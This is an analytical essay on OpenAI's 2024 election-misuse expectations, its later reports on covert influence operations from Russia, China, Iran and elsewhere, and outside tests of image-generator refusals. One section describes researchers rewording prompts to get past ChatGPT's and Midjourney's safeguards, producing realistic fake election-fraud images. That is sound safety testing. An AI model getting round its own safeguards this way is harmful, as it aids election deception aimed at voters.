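# OpenAI's 2024 election-misuse fears and what its influence-operation reports later found

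## What OpenAI expected and promised in January 2024

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which in 2024 generated images with DALL·E, another OpenAI product. More than 50 countries held high-stakes elections that year. Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections* pointed out that it was also the first big election cycle in which voters, governments and campaigns could all readily use such tools. In a post of 15 January, *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, OpenAI (2024) named the abuses it was preparing for and the rules meant to stop them. From May, it also published threat reports describing misuse of its products that it had found and stopped. How far these findings can be compared with its earlier fears depends partly on what OpenAI promised in January and where those fears came from.

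### Covert influence operations and the price of text

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same definition and adds that neither the truth of the message nor the identity of the sender matters. The definition therefore covers a government that spreads accurate news through invented citizens, but not a candidate who lies under her own name. The best-known operator is Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. In 2016 they used Facebook to organise both protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Some operators aim to rouse people who already agree with them, or to crowd out an awkward story, rather than to persuade.

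Running fake personas takes a lot of work, and shortcuts expose the operators. Each persona needs a supply of posts in the right slang, and networks that pasted the same text across many accounts were easy to detect. The fake journalists of the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, began to plagiarise one another until an editor noticed. People linked to the Internet Research Agency then tried hiring real freelance writers, but that operation came to light when the writers looked into the outlets they were working for. A language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, seemed to avoid both problems because it could produce new wording each time and operators would not need to hire anyone.

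Goldstein and colleagues reduced the saving to a small formula. Suppose an operator pays *w* dollars an hour, and a worker can either write *H* posts an hour or check *R* machine-written ones. Each machine draft costs *c* to generate, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. Then *n* posts written by hand cost *n* × *w*/*H*. With the machine, the operator has to generate and check 1/*p* drafts for every usable post, so the bill is (*n*/*p*) × (*c* + *w*/*R*). If the model already exists and the operator merely uses it, *c* is close to nothing, and the machine wins whenever

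*R*/*H* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, the worker saves time as long as reading five drafts is faster than writing one post, which is easy when posts are the length of a tweet.

The formula covers only production. The same paper splits an AI-assisted operation into four steps: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and they come to believe it. Cheap writing does little for the third step, and helps with the fourth only if the text is also good. The authors knew this, and cited a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial effect on political attitudes from interacting with Internet Research Agency accounts. The cost argument is therefore a much better reason to expect more propaganda than to expect more influence.

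### From GPT-2 to the Senate

OpenAI had been worrying about misuse of its models for five years. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company released a model 8% of the size instead, and in May it moved to what it called a staged release, with larger versions at intervals, MIT Technology Review reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to The Verge (2019), and it released the full model.

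It is hard to know how reassuring that is. Goldstein and colleagues note that once people can download a model, its developers can no longer monitor how they use it. But requests to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other firms build products on its models, go through OpenAI, which can track use and close accounts. OpenAI's later threat reports depend on this access.

The 2023 paper was the most careful statement of the fear before the election year. Researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote it, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They grouped their expectations under actors, behaviour and content, three headings common in disinformation research.

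They expected falling costs to attract more propagandists of more kinds, and thought automation might give firms that sell propaganda an advantage. One researcher had already adapted a public model to the style of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages there. A Harvard medical student had used GPT-2 to write comments on a Medicaid proposal and sent them to Idaho's government. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

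On behaviour, they expected bigger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and some new tactics, chiefly chatbots that try to persuade a target one to one. They could point to a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 state legislators over 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some topics the legislators answered both kinds at the same rate, and on others they answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often.

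The paper suggested that models would help most with content when propagandists did not know their target's language or culture. It also suggested that such propaganda would probably be harder to discover, since the same message could be worded in many different ways. In one experiment, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 had been nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

These demonstrations were experiments and stunts with no hostile operator behind them. The nearest precedent in real operations was the use of AI-generated profile photos, which had become common. The paper suggested that this was probably due in large part to websites that made such faces easy to create, and it listed an equally easy tool for text among the developments that could change the outlook. ChatGPT had been public for several weeks when the paper appeared in January 2023.

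The paper made "a high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but called their exact use unclear and described its projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts". OpenAI was slightly bolder in its own summary of the paper, writing that the models "will likely transform online influence operations". The summary also predicted that if companies keep their best models under control, propagandists will probably turn to open-source ones. This matters for reading the threat reports because OpenAI cannot see how people use other developers' models as well as it can see how they use its own.

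At a congressional hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether models that can predict survey answers might help companies, campaigns or foreign actors steer voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing). He was mainly worried that models could manipulate and persuade people in individual conversations, with an election due the following year. He was "nervous" about this, but recalled that people had soon learned to distrust photoshopped images and expected them to adjust again, faster and on a larger scale. He wanted companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI, and thought some regulation would be wise.

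### The post of 15 January 2024

In the January post OpenAI wrote that it works to anticipate and prevent abuse "such as" misleading deepfakes, scaled influence operations and chatbots impersonating candidates. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video showing a real person doing or saying what they did not. On the danger Altman had stressed in the Senate, the company admitted ignorance: it was "still working to understand" how well its tools might serve personalised persuasion. The measures it announced, some of them already in force, were these:

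- Nobody may build applications for political campaigning or lobbying with OpenAI's models, at least until the company knows more about persuasion.
- Nobody may build a chatbot that pretends to be a real person, such as a candidate, or an institution, such as a local government.
- Applications may not put people off voting, whether by misstating when, where or by whom votes can be cast or by calling a vote meaningless.
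- DALL·E declines requests for images of real people, candidates included.
- Images from DALL·E 3, the version then current, carry a cryptographic record of their origin under a standard called C2PA. OpenAI was also trying out a classifier, a program to recognise DALL·E images, which it meant to offer to journalists, platforms and researchers.
- ChatGPT sends Americans who ask procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a voting-information site, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

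The listed measures cover the three abuses unevenly. They include a specific rule on candidate chatbots, and a refusal policy and a labelling scheme for deepfakes. In May 2024 slides that the California Senate put online, OpenAI (2024) added that it had not released its video generator, Sora, and that only researchers had access to Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool. The January post has no dedicated rule on scaled influence operations, though its bans on campaigning and impersonation would cover some of them. For the rest, the company pointed to a team from several departments, including threat intelligence, that would investigate abuse as it arose. Labelling does not help much against these operations either, because the C2PA record is attached to an image file, while anyone can copy raw text without leaving a trace of its source. Yet by November OpenAI was calling the disruption of covert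 influence operations a central part of its election work that year.

OpenAI could also change the rules itself. Axios noted on the day of the post that the company had quietly removed a ban on military uses from its policies the week before.

The referrals to voting information are the easiest of these measures to count. In an update of 8 November 2024, OpenAI reported that roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the US election. On election day and the day after, around 2 million responses told people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. OpenAI also estimated that it had refused over 250,000 requests for images of candidates and leaders. The referral figures count responses, so they may include the same person more than once, and OpenAI did not report how many people followed the advice.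 The figures are evidence that the feature worked at scale, but they don't measure how much abuse there was.

In the post, OpenAI did not give a probability for any of the three abuses, or estimate how many operations it expected, how many people they might reach or how much harm they might do. A forecast can be scored strictly only if it has a clearly defined event, a deadline and a stated probability. OpenAI gave only examples of the risks it was preparing for. We can still check whether each kind of abuse occurred and how far it got. But a year with little abuse would not by itself show that OpenAI had exaggerated the risks, because it was also working to prevent them.

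### The first ban

The chatbot rule was first tested within the week. Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was running a long-shot campaign against President Biden for the Democratic nomination, and two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had set up a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support it. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election independently of the candidate. This one had received $1 million from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. Krisiloff had once been Altman's chief of staff. The group hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which used ChatGPT's technology and talked with voters in real time in an imitation of Phillips's voice.

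OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, four days after the post and four days before the New Hampshire primary. It told reporters the following Monday that the developer had been "knowingly violating" its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating someone without consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly thought the bot was acceptable, according to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). Delphi apologised and barred political organisations from its platform.

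Dean.Bot was a mild case. The site carried a notice that visitors were talking to an AI voice bot and that it might get things wrong, so it is debatable whether the bot was "pretending" to be Phillips in the sense of the January post. It much more clearly broke the campaigning rule. The site was also openly a tool about the candidate, not a covert influence operation.

OpenAI's suspension came after The Washington Post asked the super PAC about OpenAI's rules and published an article on the bot. Krisiloff told the newspaper that after its questions he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source software in the bot. The replacement stayed up until late on Friday, when Delphi chose to comply with the suspension and switched it off. The move to open-source models that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier therefore happened, on a very small scale, in the first enforcement case.

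Altman's main worry that spring was still one-to-one persuasion, as it had been at the Senate hearing. On 7 May 2024, in a public conversation hosted by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he agreed with the interviewer that the "predicted flood of misinformation" had not arrived, but added, "We still might" (*Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, 2024). He was not greatly troubled by more of the same kind of misinformation, because platforms had built defences and the public had grown warier. He wanted more of the monitoring to focus on one-to-one persuasion, and said the company would stay "paranoid" until the elections were over. Later that month, OpenAI published its first report on the influence operations it had disrupted.

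## What OpenAI's influence-operation reports found

In 2024, OpenAI published three accounts of covert influence operations it had found that used its models: a report on 30 May, a post on 16 August about one Iranian operation, and a longer report in October. The operators came from Russia, China, Iran, Israel, Rwanda and the United States. OpenAI judged that hardly any of the operations had reached significant numbers of real people, and graded them on a scale that one of its own investigators had devised.

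### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020, when he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. He later joined OpenAI, where he wrote the May report and, with Michael Flossman, the October one. Investigators can rarely find out whether propaganda changed anyone's mind. The scale gets round this, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains, by tracking how an operation moves between platforms and which influential voices amplify it. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo set out six categories:

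- **Category 1:** the operation stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- **Category 3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** it leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
- **Category 5:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
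- **Category 6:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

None of these categories requires a count of how many people saw the message. An operator who posts on both Telegram and X without attracting any real readers can still be rated Category 2, and OpenAI used the category this way. A high rating depends on who repeated the message. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has limits for others. An attempt to sway a few officials in private, for example, could succeed and still score low.

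### Five operations in May 2024

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covered five operations that the company had disrupted over the previous three months.

| Operation | Origin | Main uses of OpenAI's models | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Debugging code to automate Telegram posts; writing political comments in Russian and English | 1 |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Writing comments in five languages; translating and correcting articles | 2 |
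| Spamouflage | China | Summarising social media posts; writing articles and comments, mostly in Chinese; debugging website code | 2 |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Writing and proofreading articles, headlines and website tags | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm | Writing articles and comments; inventing people and their biographies | 2 |

Bad Grammar was rated lower than the others because it kept to Telegram, not because its audience was smaller. IUVM was rated 2 for having branded accounts on three social networks, though these had only 10, 76 and 274 followers. Zero Zeno's YouTube channel had posted one video, which nobody had watched. Some of Spamouflage's posts appeared to have been seen only by OpenAI's investigators. Bad Grammar aimed many of its comments at three Telegram channels, one of which posed as a conservative American veteran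 but, according to Meta, was run from Iran.

OpenAI looked for authentic engagement, that is, likes, replies, shares or follows from real people outside the operation. Counting shares alone would have made Doppelganger's campaign on X look successful. Its typical post there had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. If a thousand real readers had shared a post, some of them would almost certainly have liked or answered it. OpenAI concluded that the gap suggested inauthentic amplification, meaning that the shares probably came from accounts set up or paid to share. The one post with replies had three, all calling it a fake. On 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, Doppelganger's posts typically got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from its own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes.

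Nimmo concluded from these cases that the models let operators write more, with fewer language mistakes, but he saw no sign that the extra volume brought in more real readers. This is what one would expect from the 2023 cost argument. In a story carried by LAist, Nimmo told reporters that operators will struggle without a credible way to put their material in front of people, however much of it there is. Operators also made careless mistakes. Bad Grammar posted ChatGPT's refusal messages as comments, and Doppelganger attached a caption about Ukraine to footage of Gaza.

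OpenAI's main finding was that the campaigns "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" through its services. Judging what AI added requires some idea of how the operations would have done without it. The evidence is best for Spamouflage, because researchers had followed it since 2019 and had seldom found it reaching real audiences. It is weaker for Zero Zeno, because Meta and X had already disabled many of its accounts, and Nimmo warned that the engagement figures might therefore be incomplete. OpenAI had also cut off the operation's work on the Indian election less than 24 hours after it began, which left little time for anyone to notice it.

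### Four networks with election content

The first operation focused on the US elections that OpenAI removed was Iranian, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024). Microsoft had exposed some of the operation's websites in early August under the name STORM-2035, and OpenAI used that information to find and ban the ChatGPT accounts involved. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators generated long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones. They also wrote short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, sometimes by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's posts. One X account attacked Kamala Harris with the hashtag #DumpKamala, while another used #DumpTrump.

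Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2. One operator had asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. OpenAI did not find that article online.

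OpenAI's October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. That total includes hackers and a gambling spammer, so it is not a count of attempts to influence elections. Four networks posted at least some election content: STORM-2035, Zero Zeno, a network in Rwanda and one OpenAI called A2Z. Only the Rwandan network posted exclusively about elections. OpenAI put all four in Category 2 and said none had used its models to go viral or build a lasting audience. It found A2Z through its own investigation, but outside researchers pointed it to the Rwandan network and STORM-2035.

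The Rwandan operators generated praise for the governing Rwandan Patriotic Front before the country's July election, and accounts on X posted it, in some cases at hundreds of tweets an hour. OpenAI counted at least thousands of posts, and none of those it identified had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Engagement was a poor guide to exposure in this case, however, because the network's hashtags sometimes appeared among the ten most popular topics on X in Rwanda, where people who followed none of its accounts could have seen them. The party's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, also promoted one of these hashtags, so OpenAI could not tell how much the generated posts had contributed. OpenAI called the network only "potentially" a Category 2 operation.

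The case also counts against an expectation in the 2023 paper that AI-written propaganda would be harder to discover because its wording could vary endlessly. There are only so many ways to praise one party in a tweet, and the more versions the operators generated, the more alike the tweets looked. Sometimes many accounts posted the same text.

The A2Z operation came closer to what people had feared. OpenAI traced it to the United States and thought it might be a commercial service, because it mostly praised Azerbaijan's government but also commented on cryptocurrency, the United Arab Emirates and the European Parliament elections. Its operators used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least eleven languages. OpenAI judged that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of paid commenters.

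A2Z saved labour but attracted few followers. OpenAI sampled about 150 of its accounts on X and Facebook and suspected that there were hundreds. The most-followed account it found on X had 222 followers, and most accounts had around 20 or fewer. The most popular Facebook post had 36 reactions. Real people sometimes replied, often enough for OpenAI to put A2Z at the top of Category 2, though some of them contradicted it.

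OpenAI banned A2Z in early June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. Because the operators relied on OpenAI's models at almost every stage, the accounts that OpenAI had identified stopped posting and stayed silent through the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some started posting again in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models, so the operators had apparently found another supplier.

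### What spread further in 2024

OpenAI rated two other cases in the October report higher than the election networks. Stop News, a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, published AI-written articles on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Its social media accounts did badly, with 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram by Meta's count. But a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had announced "information partnerships" with its British-themed sites. OpenAI rated Stop News Category 3 mainly because these partners were real organisations outside the network. It did not know how the operators had arranged the partnerships or whether anything came of them.

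The deception that spread furthest was a hoax about AI. On 18 June an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, because its code was invalid and misnamed the model. The person behind it was probably in the United States. One screenshot showed the original post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, just short of breaking into mainstream news. Many people evidently found it easy to believe that Russian trolls were using ChatGPT incompetently.

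Bet Bot, a spam network, came closest to Sam Altman's main worry, one-to-one persuasion. It generated replies with links to gambling sites that appeared to be meant for private messages on X. The private messages almost never mentioned politics, and the prompts suggested that many of the people being messaged were sceptical or did not gamble. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the replies, since such messages are not public, and had no data on how many people clicked. If someone had tried to persuade voters in the same way, public likes and shares would have revealed little about it.

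In its November update, three days after the US election, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that US election-related influence operations had gone viral or built sustained audiences through its models. The statement does not cover operations that used other companies' models or no AI model.

### Higher ratings in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI ended a run of low ratings by placing a Chinese operation, "Sponsored Discontent", in Category 4. The operation had written short comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia and long articles in Spanish criticising the United States. The comments got little attention, but Latin American news sites published the articles, in some cases as sponsored content. OpenAI said that the operators might have paid for at least some of the placements and that it could not measure how many people had engaged with the articles. Nimmo told reporters that investigators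 could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

Operators that OpenAI had banned in 2024 also came back. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described a second round of bans in the Iranian case, after the operators again generated batches of English and Spanish comments for accounts posing as local residents. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that the Stop News operators had returned and were now also making videos with other companies' AI tools and posting them on YouTube.

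In February 2026 OpenAI described a much larger Chinese effort, which it had learned about mostly from progress reports that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to polish. The reports covered "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. They pointed to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the operators' own equipment, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). They also mentioned plans for a large influence operation that would rely partly on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the reports were accurate, OpenAI learned of a big operation because one person used ChatGPT to edit them, and the operators could produce propaganda with other models without OpenAI seeing it.

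OpenAI's June 2026 report came closest to the US midterm elections that November, though it was about a policy debate and not the vote. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. Some of their posts attacked American data centres. The operators also posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, which OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) called an apparently new tactic. OpenAI rated the campaigns 1 and 2. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which was raising money to build data centres, was not a neutral party. It also noted that OpenAI had not claimed foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centres.

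Later that summer OpenAI exposed an operation that had gone to much greater lengths to look respectable. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled from the site were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Few people saw those posts, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

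On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had got much further. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, gives their ratings as Categories 4 and 5 and calls them OpenAI's first high-impact cases. However, an earlier operation, "Sponsored Discontent", had already reached Category 4.

The Category 5 operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was Russian and worked in Latin America. It aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators ran a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write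 internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the falsehoods spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

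Those denials are useful evidence because officials and fact-checkers issued them independently of the operators. The operators' own reports are less reliable, since people writing to a superior have a strong incentive to exaggerate their success. Even so, "Dark Clark" is a clear exception to the finding of low reach. It is much less clear how much AI contributed to its success, since the operation relied on real researchers and a plausible institution.

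The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", allows a more direct comparison because its operators used ChatGPT for two kinds of propaganda at once. They generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which failed much as those of 2024 had, attracting few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' articles and pitch them to editors. The articles reached established publications because editors accepted them. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

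## Refused candidate images and the deepfakes that appeared

Most of the operators in OpenAI's threat reports used its models to write text. The company's main evidence on misleading deepfakes, the first abuse it had named in January 2024, is one estimate published outside those reports. In the 8 November 2024 update to its January post, OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. The May 2024 threat report adds only that the models refused to produce images of European politicians for the Russian operation Doppelganger.

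### What the 250,000 refusals count

The total works out to more than 8,000 refusals a day, so there was plenty of demand for such pictures. The number of deepfakes the filter prevented is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI did not report how many people made the requests or what they wanted the pictures for. Anyone who kept rephrasing a rejected request could have added several refusals to the total, and a request for Trump riding a dinosaur counted the same as one for a fake arrest photo.

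The most important missing figure is the number of requests that succeeded. Without it, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell from a quarter of a million refusals whether the filter missed almost no requests or many. The estimate also covers only five politicians, one month and one company's tool. People whose requests ChatGPT refused could try another image generator.

### Outside tests of the refusals

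Outside researchers could at least check how often the filter failed when they tried to defeat it. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, published a test of four image generators. Its researchers ran 40 prompts about the US election on each, for a total of 160 runs. Half the prompts asked for images of Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and half for apparent evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers tried each prompt as written, then reworded it to try to get round the safeguards. They counted a run as a failure if the image matched the request and at least two of three researchers found it realistic and potentially misleading.

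| Tool | Failures, candidate prompts | Failures, voting prompts | Failures, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

(DreamStudio's candidate rate and the 24% follow from the other figures.)

ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, did best. It blocked every prompt for an image of a candidate. It produced no realistic images until the researchers reworded their prompts, and then it produced images of supposed fraud or intimidation in 11 of 20 runs. OpenAI's January promise to decline images of real people did not cover these. A picture of ballots in a rubbish bin doesn't need to show a real person, but it could support a false claim about a stolen election at least as well as a fake photo of a candidate. The 250,000 figure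 does not include refusals of such images.

The test's samples are small, so zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The scores also mix refusals with picture quality. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but it scored fairly well because many of its images had obvious errors. A company that improved its image model without changing its rules would get a worse score.

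The group tested ChatGPT and Midjourney again that June with prompts about Biden, Trump, Olaf Scholz, Donald Tusk, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. ChatGPT failed 3.3% of the time and Midjourney 40%, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024). Midjourney failed half the time for Biden and Trump, although the company had said in March that it intended to block images of both men. The drop from 28% in the earlier test doesn't show that ChatGPT improved, because the retest left out voting images, which had caused all of its earlier failures. If the same 3.3% rate had applied in the month before the election, about 8,500 misleading images would have got through alongside the 250,000 refusals. This figure is only illustrative, because the testers were trying to defeat the filter and most users presumably were not.

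Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Kayser-Bril generated 8,700 images of German candidates with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, a study for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch. The prompts were harmless, such as a named candidate giving a speech. The three tools together failed to produce an image only 40 times, and Kayser-Bril concluded that OpenAI was not keeping to the measure it had announced.

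However, the pictures rarely looked like the candidates. DALL·E's software rewrote prompts before drawing, and in one case it replaced the name of Hannah Neumann, a Green politician, with "a blonde female politician". Another candidate, Alexandra Geese, was sometimes drawn as a goose, and she considered herself lucky. OpenAI had broken its promise as worded, but someone who wanted a deepfake of Neumann would have got a picture of a stranger, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how well the safeguards worked for little-known candidates.

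### The deepfakes of 2024

OpenAI's filter applied only to images made with its own tools, but voters could encounter deepfakes made with any tool. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In 19 of the 22 cases of campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve the material rather than to mislead anyone.

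The other 39 cases were deceptive, though four of these were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. One of the best-known cases was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of Biden's voice told people not to vote. It was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily.

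Many deceivers did not use AI. They made cheap fakes, which are misleading media produced by ordinary means such as cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which cheap fakes about the US election outnumbered AI-generated ones seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. Like OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, Kapoor and Narayanan see distribution as the main obstacle for deceivers. They also say misinformation mostly works on people who already agree with it and don't look closely at its quality.

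The cost estimates are good evidence that a determined deceiver did not need AI, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. A few hundred dollars would deter many casual pranksters, and the cost would soon add up for someone who wanted hundreds of versions.

The study also depends on one press database, which contains what journalists noticed and recognised as AI, so a convincing fake in a private group chat would probably be missing. One video in it featured a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the low total might reflect missing entries, but note that a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries. If that list also relied on public reports, it would lack many of the same cases.

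Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, offer a different explanation for why there were so few deepfakes. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others working against propaganda, and in India also to people who made political content. They use "deepfake" only for material that attacks its subject and hides the use of AI, and found that it was a small part of what people made. Indian creators often made the AI obvious. Some put Prime Minister Narendra Modi into a video of a dancing rapper. One consultant made a candidate's image deliberately cartoonish and found it worked just as well.

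The creators said they held back mainly because they feared prosecution and feared losing work if clients or colleagues caught them deceiving people. In Taiwan, anyone who spreads a deepfake of a candidate can be imprisoned. Shared knowledge also helped people recognise fakes. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center recognised a fake video of an American politician because a real statement of that kind would have caused an international outcry.

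These restraints work on people with a reputation and a livelihood to protect, but Daepp and colleagues found that they did little to stop anonymous troll accounts or operators abroad. The safeguards built into AI models affected what ordinary volunteers made but did not stop technically skilled people. If that is right, OpenAI's refusals probably stopped many casual users but few professionals. The evidence comes from interviews, and creators have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they are careful.

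If distribution is the main obstacle, better tools for making deepfakes should change little. But if deepfakes are rare because respectable people are afraid or embarrassed to make them, they could quickly become common once those people stop worrying.

### A looser rule in 2025

OpenAI later relaxed its restrictions on images of public figures. On 25 March 2025 it introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as "significantly more capable" than DALL·E 3 and able to make photorealistic pictures. Under the new policy, quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*, ChatGPT could depict public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI expected benefits for education, satire and political speech.

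Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm, and did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. A candidate now had to ask for a safeguard that DALL·E had applied by default. A refusal count from after March 2025 would therefore not be comparable with the 250,000 refusals in 2024, because many of those requests would have been acceptable under the new rule.

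Canada voted about five weeks later. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined election-related images on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.86% of them as deepfakes, a term it uses for AI-generated images in general. Most were benign, and the harmful ones attracted very little attention. Right-leaning accounts shared deepfakes more often than other accounts did, frequently to defame someone. The percentage covers images from any generator, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's change had an effect.

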